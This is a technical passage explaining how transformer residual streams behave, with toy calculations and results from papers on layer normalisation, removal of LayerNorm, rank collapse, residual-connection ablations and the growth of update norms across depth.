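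x_final = e + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n

This is linear in the updates, with every weight equal to one. Now add a vector v to the stream after block q. Blocks 1 to q have already run, so their updates stay as they were. Block q + 1, however, reads a stream that contains v and computes a new update, u′_{q+1}. Block q + 2 reads a stream that differs both by v and by the change in the previous update, and so on to the top:

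x′_final = x_final + v + (u′_{q+1} − u_{q+1}) + … + (u′_n − u_n)

We need the differences in brackets to predict the result of adding v, and the addition gives no information about them. They depend on the MLP blocks, the normalisation and the attention patterns, none of which is linear.

The two-token example shows how this fails. After the attention block, the vector at position B was (0, 0.55, 0.8, 0). Suppose the next block is an MLP with no normalisation and one neuron, which reads coordinate 3, subtracts 1, sets negative results to zero, and adds the result to coordinate 4. At 0.8 the neuron is off. If v adds 0.1 to coordinate 3, the neuron stays off, and the final vector is just the old one plus v. If v adds 0.5, coordinate 3 rises to 1.3 and the neuron adds 0.3 to coordinate 4. If v adds 1, the neuron adds 0.8, so doubling v has more than doubled the neuron's output.

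Attention patterns can change just as unevenly. In the induction example, a score of 4 gave the matching position 93% of the attention. Halving the previous-token head's update halves the score to 2, which lowers the attention to 65%. Doubling the update raises the attention only to 99.9%.

Hewitt adds that even in a network without residual connections, the final vector is a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest. Every network's final vector can be written as such a sum, so the sum doesn't make a network linear.

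This comparison is correct, but it proves less than the argument about v does. A sum with only one nonzero term can't be divided into separate contributions. In the larger gpt-oss model, all 73 terms have a weight of one, and each reaches the final normalisation and the unembedding without passing through another block. So the residual connection changes what we can record about a run, though it doesn't let us predict the next run.

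Hewitt also denies that blocks read or write linearly in any useful sense. He points out that starting with a matrix multiplication does not make a function any more linear. His case against linear writing is weaker, because it relies on a formula in which the MLP block ends with a normalisation, as in models like Olmo 3. In a pre-norm model such as GPT-2, the MLP block ends with a matrix multiplication, so its update is exactly a constant plus a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. The activations are still non-linear in the input.

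Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the stream, works to some extent, and Hewitt doesn't claim that methods based on addition fail. He suggests that residual connections may make additive functions easier for a model to learn. But that is a hypothesis about training, and he wants researchers to judge such methods by their results rather than justify them by citing the architecture.

### What is linear, and when

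Despite this objection, the model retains some linearity. If we fix the attention patterns and leave out the MLP blocks, the logits are linear in the token embeddings, apart from constant terms, as in the path expansion. If the model uses normalisation, we also have to fix its scales. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the activation function in an MLP block prevents the same treatment there.

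Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, found a way to include the MLP blocks too, at a price. Many recent models use activation functions such as Swish, which multiplies its input by a gate:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x)

Golden freezes the gate, the attention patterns and the normalisation scales at the values they had during the run. This leaves one matrix per input token, and multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the products gives the model's final vector. For Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error of this sum was below 10⁻¹³, close to the precision of the arithmetic.

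However, these matrices hold for one text only, so Golden has to recompute them for every text, which takes about ten seconds for eight tokens in a model with 3 billion parameters. They do not correctly describe how the output responds to even small changes in that text. For example, the gate of a single Swish at x = 1 is 0.731, so the frozen function is 0.731x, which gives the correct output of 0.731. If x then rises slightly, the real output rises by 0.928 times as much, because the gate value also rises, but the output of the frozen function rises by only 0.731 times as much. The ordinary derivative gives the right response to a small change, but multiplying it by x = 1 gives 0.928 instead of the correct output of 0.731.

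A block might still be nearly linear over ordinary text. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block*, measured this for the MLP blocks of three small models. He fitted a linear map plus a constant from each block's inputs to its outputs, then checked how much of the variance in fresh outputs it explained. In GPT-2, the fit explained 99.6% of the variance for the third block and 22% for the ninth. The architecture doesn't determine how linear an MLP block is, since Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2 but quite different results across its blocks. Replacing GPT-2's second MLP block with its linear fit raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 1.1, while the same replacement in Pythia raised it by 63.

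High similarity between layers can also make a model look more linear than it is. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found that a linear map takes the stream at one layer to the stream at the next almost perfectly, with a similarity score of 0.99. The score fell when they subtracted the part that the residual connection carries over, which they attribute to the small size of the updates. If an update is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, copying the old stream accounts for 99% of the new stream's squared length. Copying is linear, so the score can be high even if the block computes its update nonlinearly.

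### How normalisation ties the updates together

Normalisation causes trouble even for the last step, from the final stream to the logits, where no later block can react. Suppose (0, 0.55, 0.8, 0) is the final vector, and apply RMSNorm with a gain of one. The root mean square is

√((0.55² + 0.8²) / 4) = 0.485

Head 2 contributed −0.45 to coordinate 2, so its share of the normalised vector is −0.45 / 0.485 = −0.93. If head 1 writes 1.6 to coordinate 3 instead of 0.8, the root mean square rises from 0.485 to 0.846, and head 2's share shrinks to −0.45 / 0.846 = −0.53 even though its contribution is unchanged. Head 1's own share rises from 1.65 to 1.89, only about 15%, although its update doubled.

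This makes it ambiguous how much a head contributed. Suppose a token's logit is the normalised value of coordinate 2, which is 1.13. Direct logit attribution, the usual way to divide it, keeps the scale fixed at 0.485 and assigns 2.06 to the embedding, 0 to head 1 and −0.93 to head 2, which add up to exactly 1.13. The alternative is to measure each head's direct effect by subtracting its update from the final stream and normalising again. Without head 2 the logit would be 1.56, so head 2's direct effect is −0.43, less than half the size of the −0.93 assigned by direct logit attribution. Without head 1 the logit would be 2.00, so head 1's direct effect is −0.87, although it wrote nothing to coordinate 2.

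Both calculations are correct. Direct logit attribution splits up the logit from this run, while the direct effect measures how the logit would change if a head's update were missing. In a linear model, the two would give the same result.

### Folding and freezing

Only one part of the normalisation is responsible for this: the division by the standard deviation σ or, in RMSNorm, by the root mean square. LayerNorm's other steps are the same for every input. Subtracting the mean of d coordinates is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix C, which has 1 − 1/d on its diagonal and −1/d everywhere else. The gains form a diagonal matrix D, and β is the vector of shifts. If the next operation multiplies by W and adds a constant b, then

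W · LayerNorm(x) + b = (1/σ) · (W D C) x + (W β + b)

So we can compute W D C and W β + b once and use them in place of W and b. This step, called folding, leaves the model's output unchanged. It absorbs everything except 1/σ, because σ depends on the input vector. With RMSNorm, W D replaces W, and the division remains.

Elhage and colleagues note that the leftover factor is a single number per position, so one can move it freely through a product of matrices. In each run, the normalisation therefore only reweights the paths that pass through it. But two paths through different layers have different factors, which makes it hard to compare their importance from the weights alone. Batch normalisation would avoid this problem, since at inference it divides by a fixed estimate that can be fully absorbed into the weights, but it performs worse in language models.

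Researchers mostly freeze the scale, treating the σ they recorded as a constant. This adds no error when they split a finished run's output into contributions from each component, but it is an approximation when they predict the effect of a change, and the error depends on how much the change alters σ.

### Models trained to do without it

Another option is to remove the division from the model. Stefan Heimersheim did this for the smallest GPT-2 model in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024). Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced σ with its average over many tokens, which turns LayerNorm into a fixed map that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they replaced the normalisations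 one at a time, starting with those in front of the MLP blocks and ending with the final one, and trained the model for a few steps after each. An extra term in the loss pushed σ towards the same value at every position. The process took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* instead removes all the normalisations together. Each normalisation outputs a mixture of the normalised vector and a fixed rescaling of the input, and a shared gate slowly shifts the mixture from the normalised vector to the rescaled input. The table compares the loss, in nats, on OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset. All three columns show results for fine-tuned models.

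| Model | LayerNorm kept | Removed one at a time | Removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss slightly, and longer training did not eliminate the increase in Baroni and colleagues' experiments. Their XL model without LayerNorm also failed badly on the Pile, a more varied dataset. Its average loss was 130 because it was wildly overconfident on a few sequences, but its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original model.

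Baroni and colleagues then compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences. In the original model, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a wide confidence interval of 30% to 66%. Without LayerNorm, the difference was necessarily zero because the two calculations become the same formula. The 49% is more informative because it shows how far a standard method can be from the effect it is supposed to estimate in an ordinary model.

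In a second test, Baroni and colleagues tried attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each activation and takes much less compute than doing the patching. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for some of the method's errors, but removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate on 480 prompts in which the model has to pick the right one of two names. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the other non-linear parts of the network. This supports Hewitt's argument, since the later blocks still react non-linearly with no normalisation left.

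Models also use the division to adjust their confidence. In the toy stream, writing a 2 to the spare coordinate 4 would raise the root mean square from 0.485 to 1.11. This would cut every other normalised value by more than half and make the model less sure of its prediction. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP block that work in a similar way, and a frozen scale hides their effect. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, which raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also more confident, with an average prediction entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The researchers suspect that the loss of the neurons' effect explains only part of this gap.

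A model without LayerNorm is therefore an imperfect stand-in for the original. The 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that these models can perform comparably without it. It is still unknown whether removal works in much larger models.

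*Gated Normalization Removal* explains why the final normalisation is the hardest to give up. It prevents the length of the final stream vector from affecting the logits. Without it, training can lower the loss just by making the vector longer. For example, if the correct token has a logit of 2 and its only rival has 1, the loss is 0.31. Doubling the vector gives logits of 4 and 2 and reduces the loss to 0.13, though the model has learned nothing new about the text. Logits then tend to grow throughout training unless an extra loss term holds the vector's length near a target. Keeping only the final normalisation is more stable, but it is the one that makes a head's share of a logit differ from its direct effect.

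### Expanding a non-linear block

In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2024) leave the model unchanged and use jets, which are Taylor expansions treated as functions, to work out how much of it fails to split. If every block were linear, a network of L blocks would be an exact sum of 2^L paths, since each path either passes through or skips each block. A non-linear block f prevents this exact split because f(a + b) generally differs from f(a) + f(b). Chen and colleagues expand f around each term, take a weighted average of the expansions, and put whatever is missing into a remainder.

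If f(z) = z², with a = 1 from the embedding and b = 3 from an earlier block, the true output is f(a + b) = 16. The first-order expansion around a gives f(a) + f′(a) · b = 1 + 6 = 7, and the expansion around b gives f(b) + f′(b) · a = 9 + 6 = 15. With weights of one half, the two paths contribute 3.5 and 7.5, leaving a remainder of 5. The rewriting is exact because these three numbers add up to 16, but almost a third of the output belongs to neither path, and other weights would divide the output differently.

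Repeating this block by block gives a full set of paths from input to logits. The remainder is zero from the first order on for a linear network, but in general it need not vanish even at high orders. Chen and colleagues describe their expansions as ways of rewriting a model, not approximating it. In the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models they tested, the logits from the expansion mostly pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's own, with a cosine similarity of 0.993 in one example. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, is the zeroth-order case with a single term.

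Chen and colleagues also checked some of the paths by intervening on the model. In Llama-2-7B, the path through one MLP block seemed to promote the ending "-ing", and ablating that block lowered the corresponding logit by 14.6. The results for attention heads were much weaker. One head in OLMo-7B appeared to complete phrases like "for … purposes", but ablating it lowered the logit by only 0.0019. They suggest that other parts of the model may do the same job, and that their analysis left out too many of the paths through each head.

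## Why attention is trained with its input added back

Developers keep the addition because transformers train badly without it, and much of the trouble comes from attention averaging the tokens' vectors. Take two tokens with stream vectors x_A = (1, 0) and x_B = (0, 1), and an attention block with a single head that attends equally to both, with no mask and with the identity as its OV matrix. The head's update is the mean m = (0.5, 0.5) at both positions. If the block replaced its input, both positions would hold m, and no later block could distinguish the tokens. With the addition, A becomes (1.5, 0.5) and B becomes (0.5, 1.5). Their difference is still (1, −1), while their mean has doubled to (1, 1).

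The addition only partly solves the problem. After ten such blocks, the difference is still (1, −1), but the mean is 1,024 times its original length, so the two vectors point in almost the same direction. This is an extreme case, because updates from ordinary OV matrices don't all point the same way.

### Rank collapse

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast tokens can become alike under more general attention. Stack the stream vectors of all positions as the rows of a matrix X. If every row is the same, X has rank one, and rank collapse means convergence to such a matrix. To measure how far away X is, subtract from every row the one vector that leaves the smallest remainder, and let r be the size of that remainder. (Size here means the square root of the largest column sum times the largest row sum, both of absolute values.)

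For L layers of attention with H heads each, no residual connections and no MLP blocks, the theorem is

r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r_0^(3^L), with c = 4βH / √d_k

where d_k is the length of a key and β is an upper limit, for every head, on the size of its query-key product W_QK times the size of its OV matrix. The formula comes from applying r_new ≤ c · r³ once per layer. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, three layers bring r down to at most 0.125, then 0.002, then about 0.000000007. Dong and colleagues call this doubly exponential, since L appears in the exponent of an exponent.

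The bound shrinks only if √c · r_0 is less than 1. Dong and colleagues give the condition as 4βH < √d_k, for inputs whose r is already small. With c = 1 and r_0 = 2, the bound grows to 8 and then to 512, and so gives no information about the network. In their experiments, collapse was much more common than the theorem guarantees.

The cube comes from the way softmax treats scores. Write each stream vector as x_i = x̄ + r_i, where x̄ is the shared part. Up to the usual division, the raw score is

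s_ij = x̄ᵀ W_QK x̄ + r_iᵀ W_QK x̄ + x̄ᵀ W_QK r_j + r_iᵀ W_QK r_j

The first two terms do not depend on j, so they shift all of position i's scores equally and softmax cancels them. The term x̄ᵀ W_QK r_j does not depend on i, so by itself it gives every position the same attention pattern. Only r_iᵀ W_QK r_j makes the patterns differ between positions, and because it multiplies two differences, it is of order r². When the head averages with these weights, the shared part comes out the same at every position because the weights sum to one. The outputs differ only because patterns that differ by order r² are applied to content that differs by order r, so the differences between outputs are of order r³. Averaging with fixed patterns would typically shrink the differences by a constant factor per layer. Here the patterns also become more alike as the vectors do, which speeds up the collapse.

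The theorem lets every position attend to every other one. With the mask of a language model, A in the toy example sees only itself and stays at (1, 0), while B moves to (0.5, 0.5), so one block halves their difference instead of removing it. Masked models collapse too, though. He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, found that in deep attention-only models without residual connections the cosine similarity between any two positions goes to 1. (This is Bobby He. Kaiming He was the first author of the ResNet paper.)

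Residual connections add shorter paths through the model. Without them, a model with six layers of two heads has 2⁶ = 64 paths, each passing through six heads. With them, it has 3⁶ = 729 paths, of which 12 pass through a single head and one passes through none. That last path carries the original differences to the top unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that a model with residual connections can avoid collapse, but not that it will. They showed that for infinitely many choices of weights, r is at least as large at the top as at the bottom. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, which would make the model useless. They left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

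MLP blocks help less. Each one multiplies c by its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. An MLP block that stretches more can slow the collapse, but it also makes the model more sensitive to small changes in its input. The paper argues that normalisation does not prevent the collapse at all, because rescaling cannot raise the rank.

Dong and colleagues also removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran each model on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed rapidly, both before and after training. MLP blocks made no visible difference, but this is hard to interpret because the trained models' MLP blocks weren't trained on such inputs. To separate collapse from trouble with training, the researchers also trained a one-layer transformer to move two points one step along two circular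 arcs, until it did so almost perfectly, and then applied it repeatedly to its own output. Without a residual connection or an MLP block, the two points drifted together. The drift became hard to see when the width was increased from 32 to 128, which tends to raise β.

The path count suggests that most of the performance of a model with residual connections comes from short paths, and a test on three small trained models supports this. Using only paths through one head, the models got more than 80% of labels right on a memorisation task, 60% on sorting letters and 65% on finding the convex hull of a set of points. Using only long paths, they did little better than guessing.

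Collapse also interferes with learning. If all positions hold the same vector, a head produces the same output whatever its attention pattern, so changing its query and key matrices has no effect and the gradients for those matrices are zero. Lorenzo Noci and others, whom He and colleagues credit with this result, also found in their 2022 paper that models without normalisation can collapse even with residual connections. Multiplying every update by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, reduces this collapse. In the toy example with ten blocks, the mean would grow about 16 times instead of 1,024 times.

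### Removing one connection at a time

Later work describes the problem in terms of conditioning. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches different directions, and its condition number is the largest of them divided by the smallest. Attending equally to two tokens means multiplying by

A = [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5]

with singular values 1 and 0. It keeps the mean and erases the difference, so its condition number is infinite. Adding the input back gives I + A, with singular values 2 and 1 and a condition number of 2. Gradients travel back through the transposes of the same matrices. Without the addition, then, an error signal about the difference between the tokens also disappears on its way down.

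*Always Skip Attention* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without softmax, the condition number of attention's output is at most about the cube of its input's. For an input with a condition number of 100, the bound allows an output of about a million. For an MLP block with a linear activation, the bound grows only in proportion to the input's condition number. But these are upper limits, so they cannot prove that attention is badly conditioned. To link conditioning to training, Ji and colleagues also assume, without proof, that the worst block limits the whole network and that the conditioning of a block's output can stand in for that of its derivatives. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) chooses starting weights that lower a bound on the condition number and reports better results on image and language tasks, but acknowledges that the bound is an indirect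 proxy.

Experiments provide stronger evidence. In a trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens, the condition number of the attention output approached a million before the input was added back and was around a thousand afterward. For MLP outputs, it was around a thousand both before and after the addition. Ji and colleagues then trained the model from scratch with one kind of residual connection removed from every layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, accuracy fell by about 2% without the connection around the MLP blocks and by about 22% without the one around attention. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the models without the attention connection failed to train. When they removed the residual connections from ConvMixer, a similar network that mixes patches by convolution instead of attention, accuracy changed by less than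 0.2%. So the dependence on residual connections seems to come from attention, not just from having many layers.

In *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, Babariya (2026) ran the same comparison on GPT-style language models. The smaller predicts single characters of Shakespeare, and the larger predicts tokens of web text. The table gives the best validation loss.

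| Residual connections kept | 10M parameters, Shakespeare | 124M parameters, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.499 | 4.577 |
| Attention only | 1.580 | 6.037 |
| MLP only | 3.350 | 7.569 |
| Neither | 3.356 | 7.584 |

Removing the residual connection around attention hurt about as much as removing both connections. At 124 million parameters, the worst of five runs with the attention connection reached a loss of 6.508, and the best of five runs without it reached 7.568. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8, so the models without it learned something, but probably not much more than how common each token is. If every position holds the same vector, a model has to make the same prediction everywhere, and the best it can do is match the token frequencies.

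These results need some caution. In Babariya's first implementation, removing either connection was equally disastrous. A later attempt to reproduce the small-scale result in the second implementation gave losses from 2.13 to 3.35 for the attention-only version, and the cause of that discrepancy is still unknown. The large baseline is also weak, because an earlier run of the same configuration reached 3.263 in a different software environment. The ranking within each set of runs is more reliable than the losses.

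Babariya also restricted how far back attention could reach in the small model that kept only the attention connection. The loss was 2.491 when each position could attend only to itself, 1.570 with access to one previous character per layer, and 1.517 with four previous characters, the best setting. Babariya notes that these results do not explain why the attention connection matters more, because there was no matching test with the other connections removed. But the model without the attention connection could attend to up to 256 characters, and its loss was 3.350, higher than that of the model limited to the current character. It had apparently lost information about even the current character, as one would expect if attention averages the tokens together and nothing restores the original.

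### Training without the addition

It is possible to train a transformer without residual connections if attention does not average so much at the start. He and colleagues first confirmed that a standard model with 36 layers fails when they remove the connections: its training loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, stalled at about 7.5, even with normalisation. They then tried three modified forms of attention. The simplest replaces the attention matrix A with

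αI + βA

where α starts at 1 and β at 0, so that each position initially attends only to itself. He and colleagues concede that this is really a residual connection placed inside the attention block. Their best method adds fixed biases to the attention scores and rescales the output at each position. They choose both so that, at the start of training, nearby positions have similar vectors and distant ones do not, at any depth. With this method, models without residual connections or normalisation reached losses of about 2.8 to 2.9 on WikiText-103. On C4, a large set of web pages, a 32-layer version matched the ordinary transformer's loss, but needed about five times as many training steps.

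In *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, He and Hofmann (2023) removed only the connection around attention and recovered the lost training speed by giving the attention matrix a large identity component and keeping the value and output matrices close to their starting values. They also found that removing the connection around the MLP blocks slowed training considerably, but did less harm than removing the one around attention without these changes, which agrees with Babariya's ranking.

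In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025) changed only the starting weights. They initialised the value and output matrices so that the OV matrix was a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which stretches all directions equally. The product of the query and key matrices started as random noise plus a multiple of the identity. A vector's dot product with itself is usually larger than its dot product with other vectors, so each position initially attended mostly to itself. They also initialised the MLP blocks orthogonally. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-Base, a 12-layer vision transformer, on ImageNet-1k with two optimisers, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and SOAP (a second-order method).

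| Model | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With residual connections | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Without, ordinary initialisation | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| Without, new initialisation | 78.1% | 80.8% |

The last two rows have the same architecture, so a network without residual connections could represent a good classifier, but AdamW failed to find it from the usual starting point. This is good evidence that the addition helps optimisation, but it does not show that a trained language model uses the residual stream as a communication channel, with late blocks reading what much earlier ones wrote. The addition could help only by keeping the gradients usable, and the trained model might still pass most of its information from one block to the next. Settling this requires looking at what the blocks in a trained model write and read, which final losses and accuracies do not measure.

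Some evidence suggests that residual connections can make a model's learned features worse. Ji and colleagues argue that the connections keep reintroducing shallow features into later layers. In their self-supervised models, removing the connections raised the score for finding the main object in an image from 32.3 to 53.5 on the VOC2012 dataset. It also improved the labelling of every pixel on VOC2012, but made it slightly worse on ADE20K when the test used features from a single layer. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) keeps the connection but gives the carried-over input less weight. In an image model trained to fill in hidden patches, this raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on the model's features from 67.8% to 72.7%. We can't tell from these results whether language models would benefit.

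Three papers from 2026 extend these methods without removing their main limits. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* combines orthogonal starting weights with a suitable optimiser and an adjusted attention temperature, which controls how sharply attention concentrates. This produces activations that are close to a normal distribution and lack the huge outliers described earlier, so storing them with fewer bits loses less accuracy. Very deep models are still difficult to train this way. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* removes both kinds of residual connection from the encoder of an image generator and also relies on special initialisation. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* makes the attention matrix orthogonal, which preserves the differences between tokens. Unless it simply reorders the tokens, such a matrix needs negative weights, so it no longer computes an average. Its tests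 used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that even simple networks classify well.

### Where normalisation helps and where it hurts

Even when attention's input is added back, a model can lose the differences between tokens if the normalisation is in the wrong place. In the two-token example, the mean's length starts out equal to each token's distance from the mean. The table shows the ratio of that length to that distance after ten blocks, using RMSNorm with a gain of one.

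| Placement | Mean relative to the tokens' distance from it |
|---|---|
| No normalisation | 1,024 |
| Post-norm | 1,024 |
| Pre-norm | 20 |
| Normalised output | 21 |

Post-norm shrinks the mean and the difference by the same factor, so in every block the mean still doubles relative to the difference. In the other two forms, the update is limited in size while the stream keeps growing, so each new update changes the stream less.

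*Transforming Rank* finds the same division in randomly initialised networks of MLP blocks. It measures how many directions of the gradient survive from the top of the network to the bottom. Post-norm networks lost directions as fast as networks without normalisation, while the decline levelled off with pre-norm and with normalised outputs. The collapse was the same when the paper kept the rescaling but stopped gradients from passing through the computation of the scale, so it does not arise because normalisation's derivative removes the direction of the vector being rescaled. It depends on how large a block's derivative is compared with the identity that the residual connection contributes. Post-norm holds this ratio constant, so every block degrades the gradient as much as the last. With pre-norm the ratio falls with depth, which preserves the gradient but also means that late blocks have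 less effect.

The paper then trained such networks on CIFAR-10 at many depths and initial weight scales. Pre-norm networks trained successfully in every case, and networks with normalised outputs behaved similarly. Post-norm networks fell towards chance accuracy (10%) when only 1% to 2% of the gradient's directions survived. These networks contain no attention, but He and colleagues also observed rank collapse in deep attention-only transformers with post-norm.

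The classic explanation for post-norm's difficulties is the size of its gradients. In 2020, "On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture" showed that at the start of training, post-norm gives large expected gradients to the parameters near the output. A high learning rate then makes training unstable, so post-norm models need warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Pre-norm avoids these large gradients, and the paper reports that pre-norm models trained without warm-up reached comparable results in less time.

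*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that hidden states in pre-norm models can grow exponentially over the layers, which can make gradients explode when the model is deep. Normalising the output of each block as well as its input limits this growth. *Peri-LN* (2025), named after this arrangement, compared it with post-norm and pre-norm in language models of 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, with five training runs for each. At the largest size, the average score on five benchmarks was 46.45 for post-norm, 56.69 for pre-norm and 58.56 with both normalisations. Post-norm scored only four points higher at the largest size than at the smallest, where it scored 42.45.

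The doubly normalised models also varied less between runs than the pre-norm models on four of the five benchmarks. On one of them, the standard deviation was 0.57 instead of 2.32. This helps anyone who can afford only one large training run. But both kinds of model normalise the input, so the comparison does not show how well the OLMo 2 design, which normalises only the output, would do at the same scale.

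## How large the updates are and where they point

Researchers measure what each block of a trained model adds by running the model on ordinary text and recording the residual stream before and after the block. Subtracting the first recording from the second gives the block's update, and researchers can compare its length and direction with the stream's.

### A first estimate

Suppose that every update has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and ignore the embedding. By Pythagoras' theorem, the stream after l updates has length

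|x_l| = √(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √l

After 99 updates the stream's length is 9.95, so the 100th update is about a tenth as long as the stream and turns it by less than 6 degrees. The second update, by comparison, turns it by 45 degrees.

Assuming equal update lengths is a reasonable starting point for a pre-norm model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that every block reads a normalised vector of the same size, so all updates have the same expected length at the start of training. Because the stream grows with depth but the updates don't, later updates are smaller relative to the stream. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this dilution and attributes it to the fixed weight of one that every update gets.

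Dilution affects the next block's input more than the final vector. In the estimate, the first and 100th updates contribute equally to the final vector. But block 2's input consists entirely of update 1, while update 100 is only a tenth as long as block 101's input. A late update may therefore have little effect on the blocks just after it and still affect the logits as much as any other update.

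### Growth in trained models

Trained models depart from the square-root estimate. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner (2023) measured the stream in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41, the stream's length grew by about 4.5% per layer, or a factor of 4.9 in total. Square-root growth would have given a factor of √(41/5), or about 2.9.

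Steady percentage growth means that the updates grow along with the stream. Both the attention and the MLP updates did so, though the attention updates seemed to fall behind from about layer 30. The angle matters too, because

|x + u|² = |x|² + |u|² + 2 x · u

If the update u is at right angles to x, the last term is zero, and u has to be 30% as long as x to lengthen the stream by 4.5%, whereas an update pointing the same way as x only has to be 4.5% as long. The measured updates were much shorter than 30% of the stream's length, so they must have pointed partly in the same direction as the stream. Both assumptions of the simple estimate fail in this model.

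Normalisation removes the stream's length before a block reads it, so it isn't obvious how a block's output could keep up with a growing stream. Heimersheim and Turner checked whether later layers have larger weights. The OV matrices grew at about the same rate as the attention updates. They fed the MLP blocks random inputs of a standard size, and between layers 30 and 43 the outputs grew at the same rate as on real text. But the random inputs gave much larger outputs than real text, and none of the MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate. They did not claim to have found the full mechanism.

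One guess is that the growth helps because old features are hard to erase. To cancel a feature exactly, a block has to write its negative at the right size, but normalisation removes the information about that size. If each new feature is written 4.5% larger than the last, the old ones fade without being cancelled. However, in some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream got shorter over part of the depth, which is possible only if blocks do cancel some of what is already there. The first position in a text also behaved differently from the rest. It has nothing earlier to attend to, so its vector hardly varies between texts, and a model can learn its scale and cancel it.

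Csordás and colleagues studied newer models, mostly on ten grade-school math problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grew rapidly while the updates grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the updates stayed about the same size through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, but in the Qwen 3 models the relative size of late updates fell less. So neither the square-root rule nor a single growth rate describes all of these models across all their layers.

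Training could compensate for dilution by giving later blocks larger weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most developers use, discourages this. But weight decay may not discourage it completely, because developers often exempt the normalisation gains, as Heimersheim and Turner noted in 2023.

### Whether late layers matter less

If late updates barely turn the stream, a model might work nearly as well without them. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing a single deep layer, particularly one beyond the 18th, usually lowered the score very little and sometimes raised it. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model tested on reading, the early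 layers were the expendable ones instead. Because these models differ in many ways besides where they normalise, Sun and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in that respect, and found the same contrast.

They explain the contrast by the derivative of a pre-norm block:

∂(x + f(Norm(x))) / ∂x = I + f′(Norm(x)) · Norm′(x)

The derivative Norm′(x) is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates, so the second term shrinks relative to the identity I as the stream grows. *Transforming Rank* found the same effect in networks of MLP blocks. Sun and colleagues measured the derivatives for LLaMA2-7B and found that they get closer to the identity with depth.

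The paper proves only that variance grows at a rate between linear and exponential, although its abstract says the growth is exponential. With all constants set to one, the paper's formula multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/σ per layer, so the variance grows roughly with the square of the depth. The proof also assumes that inputs and weights are independent, but the GPT2-XL measurements show that real updates are correlated with the stream.

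It is also not settled whether growth causes the weakness of late layers. Sun and colleagues found that a modified normalisation, designed to slow the growth, lowered the loss in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the same modification and found, by three measures, no discernible increase in how much the model used its later layers. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did increase their use. However, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied depth at fixed width and found that deeper pre-norm models had both a larger final variance and less effective layers. That supports a connection, but both could result from depth without one causing the other.

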